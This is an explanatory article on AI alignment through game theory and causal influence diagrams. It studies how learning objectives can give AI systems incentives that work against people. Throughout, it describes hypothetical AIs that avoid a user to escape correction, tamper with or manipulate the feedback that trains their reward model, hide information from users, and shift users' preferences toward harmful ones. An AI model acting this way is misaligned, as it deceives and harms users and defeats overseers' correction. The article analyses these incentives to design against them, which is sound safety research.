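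The designer is the leader in this account, and the people who supply the comparisons may also respond to the designer. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on raters who misreport their preferences to steer the finished model. Suppose a designer averages two people's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. One thinks an answer deserves 0.8 and the other 0.4, so honest reports give 0.6. If the first rater reports 1, the average moves to 0.7, closer to what she wants. The designer has committed to a way of combining scores, and the raters best respond to it.

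Cai and colleagues reverse the roles in a method called STA-RLHF, in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. This makes sense if developers refit the reward model as the assistant's answers change, because the assistant's objective can then account for how the refitted model will score those answers. It also makes feedback tampering possible if the new scores come from people the assistant has influenced. In the designer-led game, the reward model stays fixed during training, so the assistant can exploit the reward model's errors but can't gain by changing it.

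A method with "Stackelberg" in its name may or may not have a person as one of the players. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trains two AI policies. The Leader writes an answer, and the Follower sees it and tries to write one that people would prefer. Training pushes the Leader towards answers that are hard to improve on. Because the Follower sees the Leader's actual answer, not just the probability of each possible answer, the Leader gains nothing by randomising.

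The method is meant for cases where people's combined preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whatever the Leader picks, the Follower has a reply that most people prefer. The Leader does best with A, which 40 percent of people prefer to the Follower's best reply, C. If the Leader picked B or C instead, only 35 or 25 percent, respectively, would prefer it to the Follower's best reply.

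In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the Follower's answers beat those from standard training and from a method based on Nash equilibria. The Follower could also improve answers from models it hadn't trained with. Pásztor and colleagues represent people in this game only through a model of their preferences. They hold that model fixed while both policies learn, so neither policy can gain by changing what people prefer.

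## Drawing the two orders as causal diagrams

It is harder to work out what a product's objective rewards it for changing when the product keeps learning from its users than when it relies on a fixed model of their preferences. Researchers work this out using *causal influence diagrams*, whose nodes are decisions, chance events and utilities (quantities that the decision-maker maximises). An arrow into a chance event or a utility stands for a causal effect, and an arrow into a decision stands for something the decision-maker knows when deciding. The arrows never form a loop, and none starts at a utility.

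### Reading an incentive off a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward when she clicks. One arrow in the diagram runs directly from posts to clicks, because some posts interest her more than others. Another runs from posts to her opinions, and a third from her opinions to clicks. The designers are happy for the system to get clicks by choosing posts that interest her, but not by changing her opinions so that she clicks more.

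To put numbers on this, suppose the system can show calm or heated posts, and the user takes on the mood of whatever she reads. Her daily clicks depend on both the posts and her mood:

| | She is calm | She is agitated |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm posts** | 5 | 2 |
| **Heated posts** | 4 | 8 |

Heated posts agitate the user and earn 8 clicks, while calm posts earn 5, so the system shows heated ones. To find out whether her mood contributes to the 8 clicks, we can keep the heated posts but give her the mood that calm posts would have left her in. She then clicks only 4 times, so the system gains 4 clicks from steering her mood.

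Everitt and colleagues build their definition on this kind of comparison. An AI has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{X_d}\big]\neq\mathbb{E}\big[U\big].$$

Here $U$ is the AI's utility, and $U_{X_d}$ is what its utility would be if $X$ took the value that $d$ would have given it, while everything else followed from the AI's actual decision.

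The diagram is enough to show that such an incentive is possible, without the click numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why the path must start at the decision, using a chess program that would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once. If no move can bring that about, the benefit has no effect on how the program plays. An older test, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), required only a path from the variable to a utility, so the resignation would have passed it.

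A missing path rules out the incentive, but an existing path shows only that the incentive would arise for some set of numbers. If heated posts earned 8 clicks from a calm user too, her mood would still affect how often she clicked on calm posts, so the path would remain. But the system would get 8 clicks whatever her mood, so it would have no instrumental control incentive on her mood. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, which the influence term measures, and the test can give the wrong answer if the arrows are wrong.

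An instrumental control incentive also differs from an influence incentive, which exists when every optimal policy changes the person relative to a baseline. In the case just described, the system still shows heated posts and agitates her, so it has an influence incentive relative to her earlier calm, but her agitation is a side effect that gains the system no clicks. A system can also have an instrumental control incentive without an influence incentive. If heated posts earned only 3 clicks from an agitated user, the system would show calm posts and leave her as she was. It would still have an instrumental control incentive on her mood, because it would lose 3 of its 5 clicks by agitating her.

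Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the original user. In the first table, that model predicts 5 clicks for calm posts and 4 for heated posts, so the system shows calm posts. Heated posts would still agitate her, but her mood no longer affects the system's utility. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts she would like. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. If the developer fitted it to records of people whom heated posts had already agitated, it would predict 8 clicks for heated posts. One remedy is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered only that post.

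### A reward model that learns while the AI acts

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines *feedback tampering* as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes tampering from gaming. An AI games a reward model by exploiting a mistake in it, as when a reward model overrated confident nonsense, and tampers by changing the process that produces the reward.

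Developers can fight gaming by collecting feedback while the AI acts, so that users can mark down each trick as it appears. But this gives the AI a way to affect its own reward model. Consider an assistant over two months. Its answers in the first month, $A_1$, affect what the user sees, $O_1$, and she bases her feedback, $F_1$, on that. At the end of the month the developer uses her feedback to refit the reward model, $M_2$, which then scores the second month's answers. That score is $R_2$, and the diagram contains the path

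$$A_1\to O_1\to F_1\to M_2\to R_2.$$

The path runs from a decision through her feedback to a utility, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the feedback. If the developer trains the assistant to maximise its score over both months, the assistant may score higher by giving first-month answers that make her easier to please in the second. If the present reward model overrates something easy to produce, the assistant may also score higher by discouraging her from giving any feedback.

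A second path may run through the assistant's own later decision. If the assistant can inspect the new reward model before it answers in the second month, there is an arrow from $M_2$ to the new answers, $A_2$, and another from $A_2$ to $R_2$. On its own, this path would give the assistant a reason to want informative feedback, which would help it choose better answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* similarly separates incentives for information from incentives for direct control. In a fitness-tracking example, the step count matters for information and physical activity matters for direct control. Everitt and Hutter count an incentive as a tampering incentive only if some path from the variable reaches a utility without passing through the AI's own decisions. The path from $F_1$ through $M_2$ straight to $R_2$ meets this condition.

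If the developer freezes the reward model, the arrow from $F_1$ to $M_2$ and the tampering path disappear, but the model's mistakes remain. *REALab* (2020), which presents a platform for studying tampering, argues that an assistant's actions can influence any mechanism by which a user gives it feedback. The user may end up approving of things she would have rejected before the assistant influenced her.

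Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an AI pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards the AI for rocks. A user on one square corrects the function if the AI passes her. On two other squares, the AI can switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between plus and minus one. An AI that maximises the reward it actually receives sets both rewards to plus one, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

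### Giving each policy its own node

The assistant's diagram represents the user as a chance event, with a fixed probability of each kind of feedback for each thing she might see. A diagram can also represent her as a decision-maker with her own utility, but decisions and utilities alone don't show everything that happens in a game.

In the two-by-two game, neither player sees the other's choice, so the diagram has no arrow between the row and the column. The path test therefore finds no path from the AI's row to its payoff through the human's column. But when the AI leads, it commits to Bottom because doing so moves the human from Left to Right, and the diagram omits this influence.

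*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds a *policy node* for each decision, which stands for the player's whole rule for making it. An arrow runs from the policy node to the decision, and arrows run between policy nodes wherever one player's best rule may depend on another's. In the two-by-two game, these arrows create a path from the AI's policy to the human's policy, then to her column and the AI's payoff. Policy nodes can form loops, since each player's best rule can depend on the other's. If each player makes one decision, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other is a Nash equilibrium.

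Hammond and colleagues also give a test for whether an arrow between two policy nodes is needed. When players best respond, one player's policy matters to another's in either of two cases:

- It affects the second player's payoff in a way that her own action and what she observes don't already account for.
- It affects what she observes.

Suppose a user can't tell whether an answer is accurate. How she should rate it depends on how often answers like it are accurate, which depends on the assistant's policy, so the first condition holds. If she could check every claim, the policy would no longer affect how she should rate a given answer. The second condition would still hold, because the policy determines which answers she gets, and a best response in the Nash sense only has to be optimal for those answers.

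In a diagram with policy nodes, Mishra and colleagues represent commitment as an intervention that sets the leader's policy node to the chosen rule and cuts every arrow into it. The leader's policy then no longer responds to the follower's, but the arrow from the leader's policy to the follower's remains. The follower in effect faces a single-player decision problem.

The follower must learn of the intervention before choosing a policy. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the importance of this with a hiring game. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability. She gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if she is hard-working or 2 if she is lazy. A firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. The firm sees only whether she went to university. In one equilibrium, the worker never goes to university,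 and the firm would reject her if she did.

Now suppose an outside authority sends every worker to university. If the firm has already fixed its policy, it rejects them all, and workers get −1.5 on average. If the firm knows about the change before it picks a policy, it realises that going to university no longer distinguishes hard workers from lazy ones. Hiring everyone earns it 0.5 on average and rejecting everyone loses it 0.5, so it hires everyone, and workers get 3.5 on average. The hidden change hurts the workers because the firm's policy can't adapt to it, and a leader's secret commitment fails for the same reason.

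### The two orders, arrow by arrow

In the diagram of the earlier example, the assistant and its user each have a policy node. The assistant's answer affects what the user sees, which affects her feedback, which affects the assistant's score. The table shows which links remain under each kind of commitment.

| Link | Nobody commits | AI commits | User commits to a rule | User commits to fixed feedback |
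|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's policy → AI's policy | present | cut | present | present |
| AI's policy → user's policy | present | present | cut | cut |
| Answer → what she sees → feedback | present | present | present | broken |

When the AI leads, it can affect the user's feedback in two ways. Suppose she learns that the AI praises nearly everyone's work, and she decides to discount its praise. The AI's policy has changed her rule for giving feedback, and the link between the two policy nodes represents this effect. The next day she sees an unusually helpful answer and approves it. Her rule hasn't changed this time, and she is responding to the answer itself.

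When the user leads, she fixes her policy node, so the assistant's policy can no longer change it. The path from the assistant's answer to her feedback remains if her policy responds to what she sees, as it did for the user who rewarded flattery at half the usual rate. The path disappears only if she gives the same feedback whatever the answer.

An ordinary diagram with one decision-maker treats the human as a fixed rule. Her feedback is a chance event with set probabilities for each thing she might see, just as it would be if her policy node were fixed. The two-month diagram was therefore a human-led model in this sense, but it still contained the tampering path.

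A diagram with one decision-maker can also miss influence when the AI leads. If a company announces that its assistant will be more cautious, users may change how they rate caution before they see any new answers. A diagram that represents users as a chance event with fixed probabilities leaves this out. For the path test to detect the effect, the modeller has to add the announcement and the users' standards as separate nodes, with an arrow from the first to the second.

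### Learning the intended reward directly

Everitt and Hutter look for objectives that remove the AI's incentive to tamper, even if it remains able to. They don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable AI may find a way around most defences.

One remedy is to have the AI judge all future events by its current reward function. It then gains no reward from having a more generous function later, but it may still have an incentive to protect the current one. In the grid, an AI that foresees how a correction would change its later actions avoids the user and gathers rocks. An AI that plans as though its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid her, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds. However, it can't prepare for corrections that it could have predicted.

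An AI can plan for corrections without trying to steer them if the process that learns its reward function is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the AI's actions don't change the reward function that the process produces on average. Everitt and Hutter, who take the term from Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, describe two ways to achieve this.

In *direct learning*, the AI tries to maximise the reward that the user intends, and treats her feedback only as evidence about it. With $\theta$ for what she wants, $S_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$ and $D$ for all the feedback the AI will have received, a plan is worth

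$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[R(S_t;\theta)\mid D\big]\Big].$$

The full expression also conditions on the states and actions the AI has observed. Everitt and Hutter class the assistance game as direct learning. Its diagram has an arrow to the reward from what the user wants, but none from her feedback.

Their result depends on three assumptions, each of which is a missing arrow:

- **Feedback affects the world only through what the AI does next.** This fails if ratings are public and attract new customers, for example.
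- **What the user wants doesn't itself affect how the world develops.** Otherwise her feedback could help the AI predict events, and the AI might provoke a reaction for that reason.
- **The reward doesn't depend on the feedback itself.** An objective that counts thumbs up breaks this assumption immediately.

Under these assumptions, every path from the user's feedback to the AI's utility passes through the AI's later decisions. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the AI's only instrumental goal for the feedback can be to make it more informative about what she wants. In the grid, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to her as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

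The weak point is the AI's model of how feedback depends on what the user wants and on what the AI did. The AI never observes what she wants, so it can't learn this model from its data alone, and the designer has to specify it. Designers often assume that she acts roughly rationally to get what she wants. That assumption describes ordinary feedback, but it may be quite wrong for feedback the AI has tampered with.

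Suppose an assistant assigns a 50 percent probability to a user liking long reports. A long report is worth 10 if she likes them and 0 if she doesn't, while a short one is always worth 4. If the assistant asks politely, she gives long reports a thumbs up 80 percent of the time if she likes them and 20 percent if she doesn't. If it nags, she gives them a thumbs up 95 percent of the time either way.

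An assistant that models this correctly learns nothing from nagging, so it expects the same 5 it would get by writing a long report without asking. If it asks politely, a thumbs up raises the probability that she likes long reports to 80 percent, and a thumbs down lowers it to 20 percent. It then writes the long report after a thumbs up and the short one after a thumbs down, for an average of 6. Whether it nags or asks politely, its belief is still 50 percent on average afterward, so it can't use her feedback to push that belief in a direction it prefers.

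Suppose the developer combines an accurate predictor of her feedback with a fixed interpretation rule that ignores nagging. The assistant predicts that nagging will get a thumbs up 95 percent of the time, and it will treat each one as 80 percent evidence that she likes long reports.

| The assistant's plan | Value if it models nagging correctly | Value if it reads all feedback alike | What the second assistant really achieves |
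|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask politely | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nag | 5 | 7.8 | 4.95 |

The second assistant nags because it expects its belief to rise to 77 percent on average. The objective still refers to what she really wants, but the learning process is no longer uninfluenceable. If the predictor also ignored the effect of nagging, the assistant would consider nagging and asking politely equally good, so it would have no reason to avoid nagging.

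A wrong model of the user can also make the AI ignore genuine corrections, because the AI doesn't learn from feedback it judges to be uninformative. Ignoring feedback is sensible when the feedback is mistaken, but harmful when the AI has misjudged the user.

Even with a correct model, the AI may have a strong enough incentive to gather information that it uses unacceptable methods. Everitt and Hutter mention an AI that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences. The car that nudged into a driver's lane to see whether she was paying attention had a milder version of the same incentive.

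### Using the feedback she would have given

The other uninfluenceable method starts with a fixed policy that the designer considers safe, because it should have very little effect on the user's feedback. The AI then maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed that policy all along:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\big(S_t;\tilde M_t\big)\Big].$$

$\tilde M_t$ is this counterfactual reward function at time $t$, and $S_t$ is still the actual state of the world. The diagram has two copies of the world, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the safe policy. The reward function from the second copy scores the events in the first. Since no arrow runs from the AI's actual actions into the second copy, the AI can't improve its score by changing how the user trains the reward function.

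In the grid, suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An AI that has learned how she corrects the reward function can work out that she would have changed the function to reward diamonds if the AI had followed this policy, so the AI gathers diamonds.

The proof again assumes that certain arrows are missing, in this case arrows connected to the AI's actual reward function. This function must not affect the world directly or carry information about how the world will develop, and the reward at a given time must not depend on the actual function at that time. Under these assumptions, the AI's only possible instrumental goal for the actual function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

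This avoids having to specify how feedback reveals what the user wants. The AI needs to predict what feedback she would have given. It can learn to do so if she reacts the same way in both worlds and it has enough data on her reactions. If months of use have changed her, the first condition may not hold unless the model also accounts for that change. Both methods can also require a lot of computation.

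Using a safe policy protects the objective from manipulated feedback, but it can also shut out honest feedback about something new. Suppose the safe policy is to give short factual answers, while the actual assistant writes long summaries. After a month the user notices that the summaries leave out risks, and she marks them down. The assistant may ignore this correction because she wouldn't have made it under the safe policy, where she would never have seen a summary.

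Everitt and Hutter suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the design in which the AI plans as though its reward function will never change. The combined AI would plan as though its learning process will never change, so it would have no reason to stop the user from replacing that process. If the assistant kept ignoring her complaint about the summaries, she could switch it to a process that uses the current reward function. Other designs target the tampering path by changing how training works. One is *decoupled approval*, which collects feedback on actions other than the ones the AI takes, and another is a short planning horizon.

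## Why an assistant that shares the human's goal may still limit what she sees

An AI that learns the intended reward directly gains nothing from skewing a user's feedback, but it may gain from making that feedback more informative, for example by changing what she sees before she responds. This can't happen in the basic assistance game, where the human sees everything and the AI sees everything except her reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which each player may see only part of the situation. It shows that even an assistant with exactly the human's goal can have reasons to give her less information than it could.

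### Seeing only part of the world

In a *partially observable assistance game*, the shared reward is still $R(s,h,a;\theta)$. After both act, the state changes to $s'$ and each player receives an observation, $o_H$ for the human and $o_A$ for the assistant, with probability

$$O(o_H,o_A\mid s',h,a).$$

Each player then has to act on its own past observations and actions. The assistant's action $a$ appears in the formula, so that action can change what the human sees even if it changes nothing else.

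Emmons and colleagues compare two signals about the state by asking whether someone who had one could produce the other from it. A signal $\hat P$ is at most as informative as $P$ if there is a function $F$, possibly a random one, such that

$$X\sim P(\cdot\mid s)\;\Rightarrow\;F(X)\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s)\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

A rounded temperature is at most as informative as the exact one, because anyone who knows the exact temperature can round it. If the reverse doesn't hold, $P$ is strictly more informative.

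The assistant's action $\hat a$ is *observation-interfering* if some other action has the same effect on the state and on immediate reward, but gives the human a strictly more informative observation whatever she does. An assistant that switches off a camera to save a dying battery doesn't interfere in this sense, because leaving the camera on would affect the battery differently.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. Interference then makes her less certain but not systematically wrong. Users of real assistants often don't know the assistant's policy.

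If the assistant sees nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference with what she sees. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine with logging off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −1/2 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 1/2. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own failures. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis that uses the same framework, describes how training on human feedback can instead produce deceptive behaviour when people see only part of what happens.

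### Passing on what only the assistant knows

An assistant may have reason to limit what the human sees when it has information she lacks. In the main example, a human wants to install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. Some of its ten versions are available, and some of those are compatible with her other software. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible. It can't send her a message, but it can remove any version from the list on her screen. She then picks a version, and she and the assistant each receive a payoff of 1 if it is available and compatible.

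In the formal example, every combination of working and incompatible versions is equally likely, provided at least one version works. With five versions available, her pick works 16 times in 31 if the assistant leaves the list alone. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, every remaining version works and she always gets a payoff of 1. Each removal counts as interference, and every optimal pair of policies requires some interference.

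The human in the example does nothing wrong. She takes the list at face value and picks something from it, which is the best she can do. Letting her state her preferences wouldn't help, because the assistant already knows that she wants a version that works. The assistant would no longer need to interfere if it had a free channel for telling her everything it has seen. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds that a supervisor who relies on her prior beliefs can miss harm that the AI knows about, unless she treats its request for oversight as a credible warning.

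Hiding part of a list can inform the human, which seems to conflict with a standard theorem that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve this apparent conflict by also defining interference for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have used another rule that had the same effects on the world and on immediate reward but would have given the human strictly more information. This comparison assumes she knows the rule the assistant follows.

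By this standard, the assistant doesn't interfere when it removes exactly the incompatible versions. The full list shows which versions are available, while the shortened one shows which are both available and compatible, and she can't work out either list from the other. Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. If a more informative rule exists, the assistant can switch to it without loss, because the human can ignore the extra detail.

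The proof assumes that the human knows the rule and adapts to it. A user who doesn't know why versions are missing can still pick well, but she may wrongly conclude that the missing ones don't exist.

### Finding out what she wants

An assistant may also interfere to learn something from the human. In another example, she chooses one of two computers for a job. Each uses either graphics processors or ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones are made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about the type of processor and a little about the brand, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant has to choose between a graphics machine and an ordinary one for her. That choice is worth 10 if it picks the type she prefers and 0 otherwise, while her own choice now is worth at most 1.

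Suppose both machines on offer are ordinary, one from each brand, and the assistant starts with even odds on each preference. If it shows her the machines as they are, she picks her favourite brand and gets 1. Her choice reveals nothing about her preference on graphics machines, so the assistant has to guess later, which is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it displays one machine as a graphics machine, her choice reveals that preference. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the later choice is worth 10, so the total is 10.5.

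Emmons and colleagues assume that the human picks whatever gives her the most immediate reward when her choice affects nothing except what the assistant learns. If she played optimally, the assistant could show her the real machines. She could pick the left one to mean "I prefer graphics" and the right one to mean the opposite, which would also yield 10.5. But they would have to agree on this code in advance, and she would have to follow it even when she preferred the other machine. Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible.

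Letting the human state her preferences works better. If both sides can send messages freely, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which she simply picks what she likes and the assistant doesn't interfere. Messages from the assistant alone aren't enough. Emmons and colleagues consider an assistant that makes so many decisions for her that asking about each one would be a nuisance.

The car that probed drivers had a similar incentive, but it made a real move, while this assistant shows something false. Telling her that the display is sometimes false might not change her choice, because any particular display could be true, but if she knew that this one was false, she would go back to choosing by brand.

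### Making her decision easier

The remaining reason applies even if neither side has private information. It assumes that the human chooses noisily, like the drivers in the merging car's reward model. Under this assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, she picks each option with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\times\text{its expected value})$. She makes fewer mistakes when $\beta$ is larger, and more when the options are close in value.

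In the example, she has to run a command with one of two settings, or flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4. For $\beta=1$, the results are:

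| What she reads | Value of the better flag, as she sees it | How often she picks it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page | 7 | 99.9% | 3.862 over both cases |
| Full page | 1 | 73.1% | |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.928 |

The summary is strictly less informative than the full page, so showing it is interference at both the action and policy levels, but it leads to a higher payoff. The full page does worse because half the time it shows her that little is at stake, and she then becomes careless. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the full page is easier to misread because it is longer, but their calculation doesn't depend on length.

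A human who always picked the better flag would get 4 with either page, so the assistant would not have this reason to limit what she sees. Giving her a way to state her preferences wouldn't help, since the assistant already knows them.

A very erratic chooser, however, can do better with the full page. At $\beta=0.1$ the full page is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because such a chooser benefits more from seeing the large difference when there is one. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a single decision, extra information doesn't hurt when $\beta$ is small enough. When $\beta$ is large, it does hurt if it reveals only how much better the best option is, not which option is best. (The printed statement of this second result has the inequality reversed, but the proof and the example support the version given here.) As $\beta$ grows further, the summary's advantage shrinks towards zero.

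Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested a related idea on 150 loan specialists, who decided which applications to approve and earned a bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw an AI's full score, and others saw only whether the score was above a threshold. With a threshold of 50 percent, chosen using the paper's theory, specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the full score and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7 percent faster than with the full score.

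The rule for disclosing the score was public, so nobody was deceived. A specialist who gives a moderately good score too little weight may reject a loan that she should approve. Grouping that score with better ones can lead her to approve it. This explanation differs from the one in the flag example. However, the specialists in this experiment had no useful information that the AI lacked. Specialists who do have such information could find it harder to combine with a coarser signal.

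Withholding can follow a different pattern when the sender has its own interests. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model of human choice to a platform that wants users to accept an offer. The platform's best policy is to give all sufficiently good offers the same badge and describe the rest individually. If the user is fully rational, the platform extends the badge to worse offers until she is only just willing to accept a badged offer. A Boltzmann-rational user would accept such an offer only half the time, so the platform does better by reserving the badge for better offers. Less rational users therefore get at least as much information. How much a system withholds is a poor guide to whether it shares the user's goal.

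### How much to hide

By hiding an option, an assistant can convey what it knows to the human, but it can also keep her from using her own information. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated game with five products. Product $i$ is worth $H_i+R_i$ to both players, with each part drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human can see $H_i$, and the assistant can see $R_i$ for some of the products. The assistant hides $k$ products, and the human picks one of the rest with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta H_i)$.

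For a given $k$, the assistant does best to hide the products with the lowest $R_i$, counting any it can't see as 0.5. Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average payoff in each setting. If the human always picks the visible product with the highest $H_i$, which is the limit for very large $\beta$, the averages can also be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no $R_i$ | Assistant sees two | Assistant sees all five |
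|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

An assistant with no private information only does harm by hiding products. One that sees two of the five values should hide one product, and one that sees all five should hide two or three. Hiding four leaves the human one option, so she can't use her own information. In the simulations too, an assistant that sees more should hide more, up to a limit.

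They also varied $\beta$ while the assistant saw two values. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more rational, hiding many products did more harm. She can never pick a hidden product in this game, so part of the gain comes from removing bad options, not from informing her. This explains the difference from the flag example, where a very erratic human did better with the full page. No people took part, and the game doesn't include the assistant's incentive to learn her preferences.

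### Does it matter who leads?

In all three examples, the assistant's shared objective has an influence incentive because, given the human behaviour each example assumes, every optimal policy changes what she picks compared with showing her everything. This incentive remains even when her strategy is fixed. If she commits to picking any version on the list, the assistant's best response is to remove the incompatible ones. The result is the same if the assistant leads by committing to remove them, because her best response is then to pick from what remains.

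Her choice of rule can affect whether the assistant has a reason to show her a false display, however. In the computer example, it has one if she commits to picking her favourite, but not if she commits to the left-or-right code.

In these examples, interference raises her expected payoff, so banning it outright would make her worse off. But the argument depends on the assistant sharing her goal. A shop's assistant that earned commission could shorten the same list to steer her towards expensive versions, and she couldn't tell the difference from the list alone. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For the software list, a button that reveals the hidden versions and the reason for hiding each would be simple to add, and she would learn more from it than from either list.

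Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that giving the human more information never lowers the shared payoff under optimal play, but can lead the assistant to defer to her less often.

These results all describe ideal play, and finding an optimal pair of policies is intractable in general. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a simpler repeated game, in which the human sees her current preference and the assistant sees only her action before it responds. They give both players efficient learning methods that earn an average reward approaching at least $1-1/e$, about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share. The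 human's preferences may change from round to round, but the guarantee requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins, so the assistant's actions cannot affect it.

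## When the human's preferences respond to the AI

An assistant's actions can also change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it soothed her worries about her health because that worked better than nagging her. Alice would end up content with her diet, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the first instruction.

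### A reward function that moves

A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them, in what they call a *Dynamic Reward MDP*:

$$\langle S,\;\Theta,\;A,\;T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),\;R_\theta\rangle.$$

$S$ and $A$ are the states of the world and the AI's actions. $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. In the assistance game, $\theta$ was fixed and the AI had to learn it. Here the AI knows $\theta$, but its actions help determine the next $\theta$ through $T$.

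The model also gives a precise form to the idea of influence relative to a baseline. Let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of always doing nothing, and let $\xi^\theta=(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1})$ be the sequence of cognitive states over $H$ steps. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

and an objective has an influence incentive, as before, if this holds for every optimal policy, even when the change is only a side effect.

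Inaction is a natural baseline for an assistant that a user can leave switched off, but a recommender has to show something. In an example about news and clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him some, which makes him a believer for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows:

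| | AI does nothing | AI shows him theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he naturally is** | 10 | −100 |
| **Bob as a believer** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises *real-time reward*, in which each step counts as Bob scores it at the time:

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1}).$$

If the AI always shows him theories, it loses 100 at the first step and earns 100 at each later one, for a total of $100(H-2)$ over $H$ steps. Doing nothing earns $10H$. Over two steps, showing him theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the AI leaves him alone. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so the AI converts him, and it has the same incentive at every longer horizon.

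Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks optimise something close to this objective, because each click depends on the user's state when she clicks.

### Scoring by the preferences he started with

One remedy is to score every step by Bob's initial preferences, $R_{\theta_0}$. A developer does roughly this when they fit a reward model to a user once and then train against it over long interactions. If Bob starts in his natural state, showing him theories reduces the reward by 100 at every step, so the AI does nothing.

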